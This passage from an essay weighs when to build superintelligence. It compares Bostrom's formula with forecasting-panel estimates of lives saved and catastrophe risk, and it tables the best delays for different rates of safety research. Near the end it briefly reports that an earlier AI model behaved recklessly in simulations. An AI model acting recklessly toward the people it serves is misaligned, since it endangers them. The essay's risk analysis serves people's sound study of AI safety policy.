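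These benefits are large, but far smaller than the ones Bostrom assumes. Rapid progress adds ten years to American lives by 2100, while he assumes a gain of more than 1,300. If superintelligence added only ten years to the 40 that the average person has left, his formula for choosing between launching now and never launching would justify a risk of up to 20%, instead of 97%. His result therefore depends heavily on a cure for ageing. This doesn't refute him, because the panel's rapid scenario describes AI that matches or beats the best people at most work, which may fall well short of superintelligence.

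The panel's forecasts also give little support to the idea that life would become twice as good. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress, and none was above 6.1.

By a rough calculation, rapid progress would save about 58 million lives if the gap in deaths from the three diseases lasted from 2050 to 2100. But the panel's experts also thought rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by eight percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the expected loss is at least 64 million lives. The two totals are close, but both leave out a lot, since people might live longer for many other reasons and a catastrophe might kill everyone.

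### Facts and values

This table shows where Bostrom's formula and the 2022 break-even rule disagree when given the same inputs, including a starting risk of 50%. The middle column counts only the remaining years of people now alive. The last column counts only humanity's chance of survival, using Ord's estimates for other dangers.

| Share of remaining AI risk that research removes each year | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
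| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | About 180 years |
| 2% | None | About 120 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | About 40 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | About 9 years |

The waits of more than a century are only illustrations, since nobody can forecast other dangers that far ahead. Whether future generations count is a question of values that no experiment could settle, and when research is slow, the answer determines the best date. When research is fast, the two sides' best dates differ by only about five years, and both sides would support a pause of at least four years.

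How fast research lowers the risk affects the best date more than anything else in the table. This is a factual question, as are the size of the present risk, the danger from other technologies, whether AI could cure ageing, and whether safety research speeds up once AGI exists. The last of these determines whether people should hurry towards AGI or take their time.

People who care only about their own lifespans would also disagree about how long to wait, because some have fewer years left to live. With a 50% starting risk and research that removes 10% of it a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 13 years for someone with 60 years left and four months for someone with ten. Even if both people accepted every fact in the model, a government would still have to decide whose interests to put first.

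Better evidence on the speed of safety research will be hard to get. Anthropic's newer models behave less recklessly in simulations than Mythos 5 did, but nobody knows how to calculate from this how much the risk of extinction has fallen. Until someone finds a way, anyone who recommends a date based on a model of the best time to build superintelligence should state the rate of safety progress they assumed, and what the date would be if the true rate were a tenth of that.
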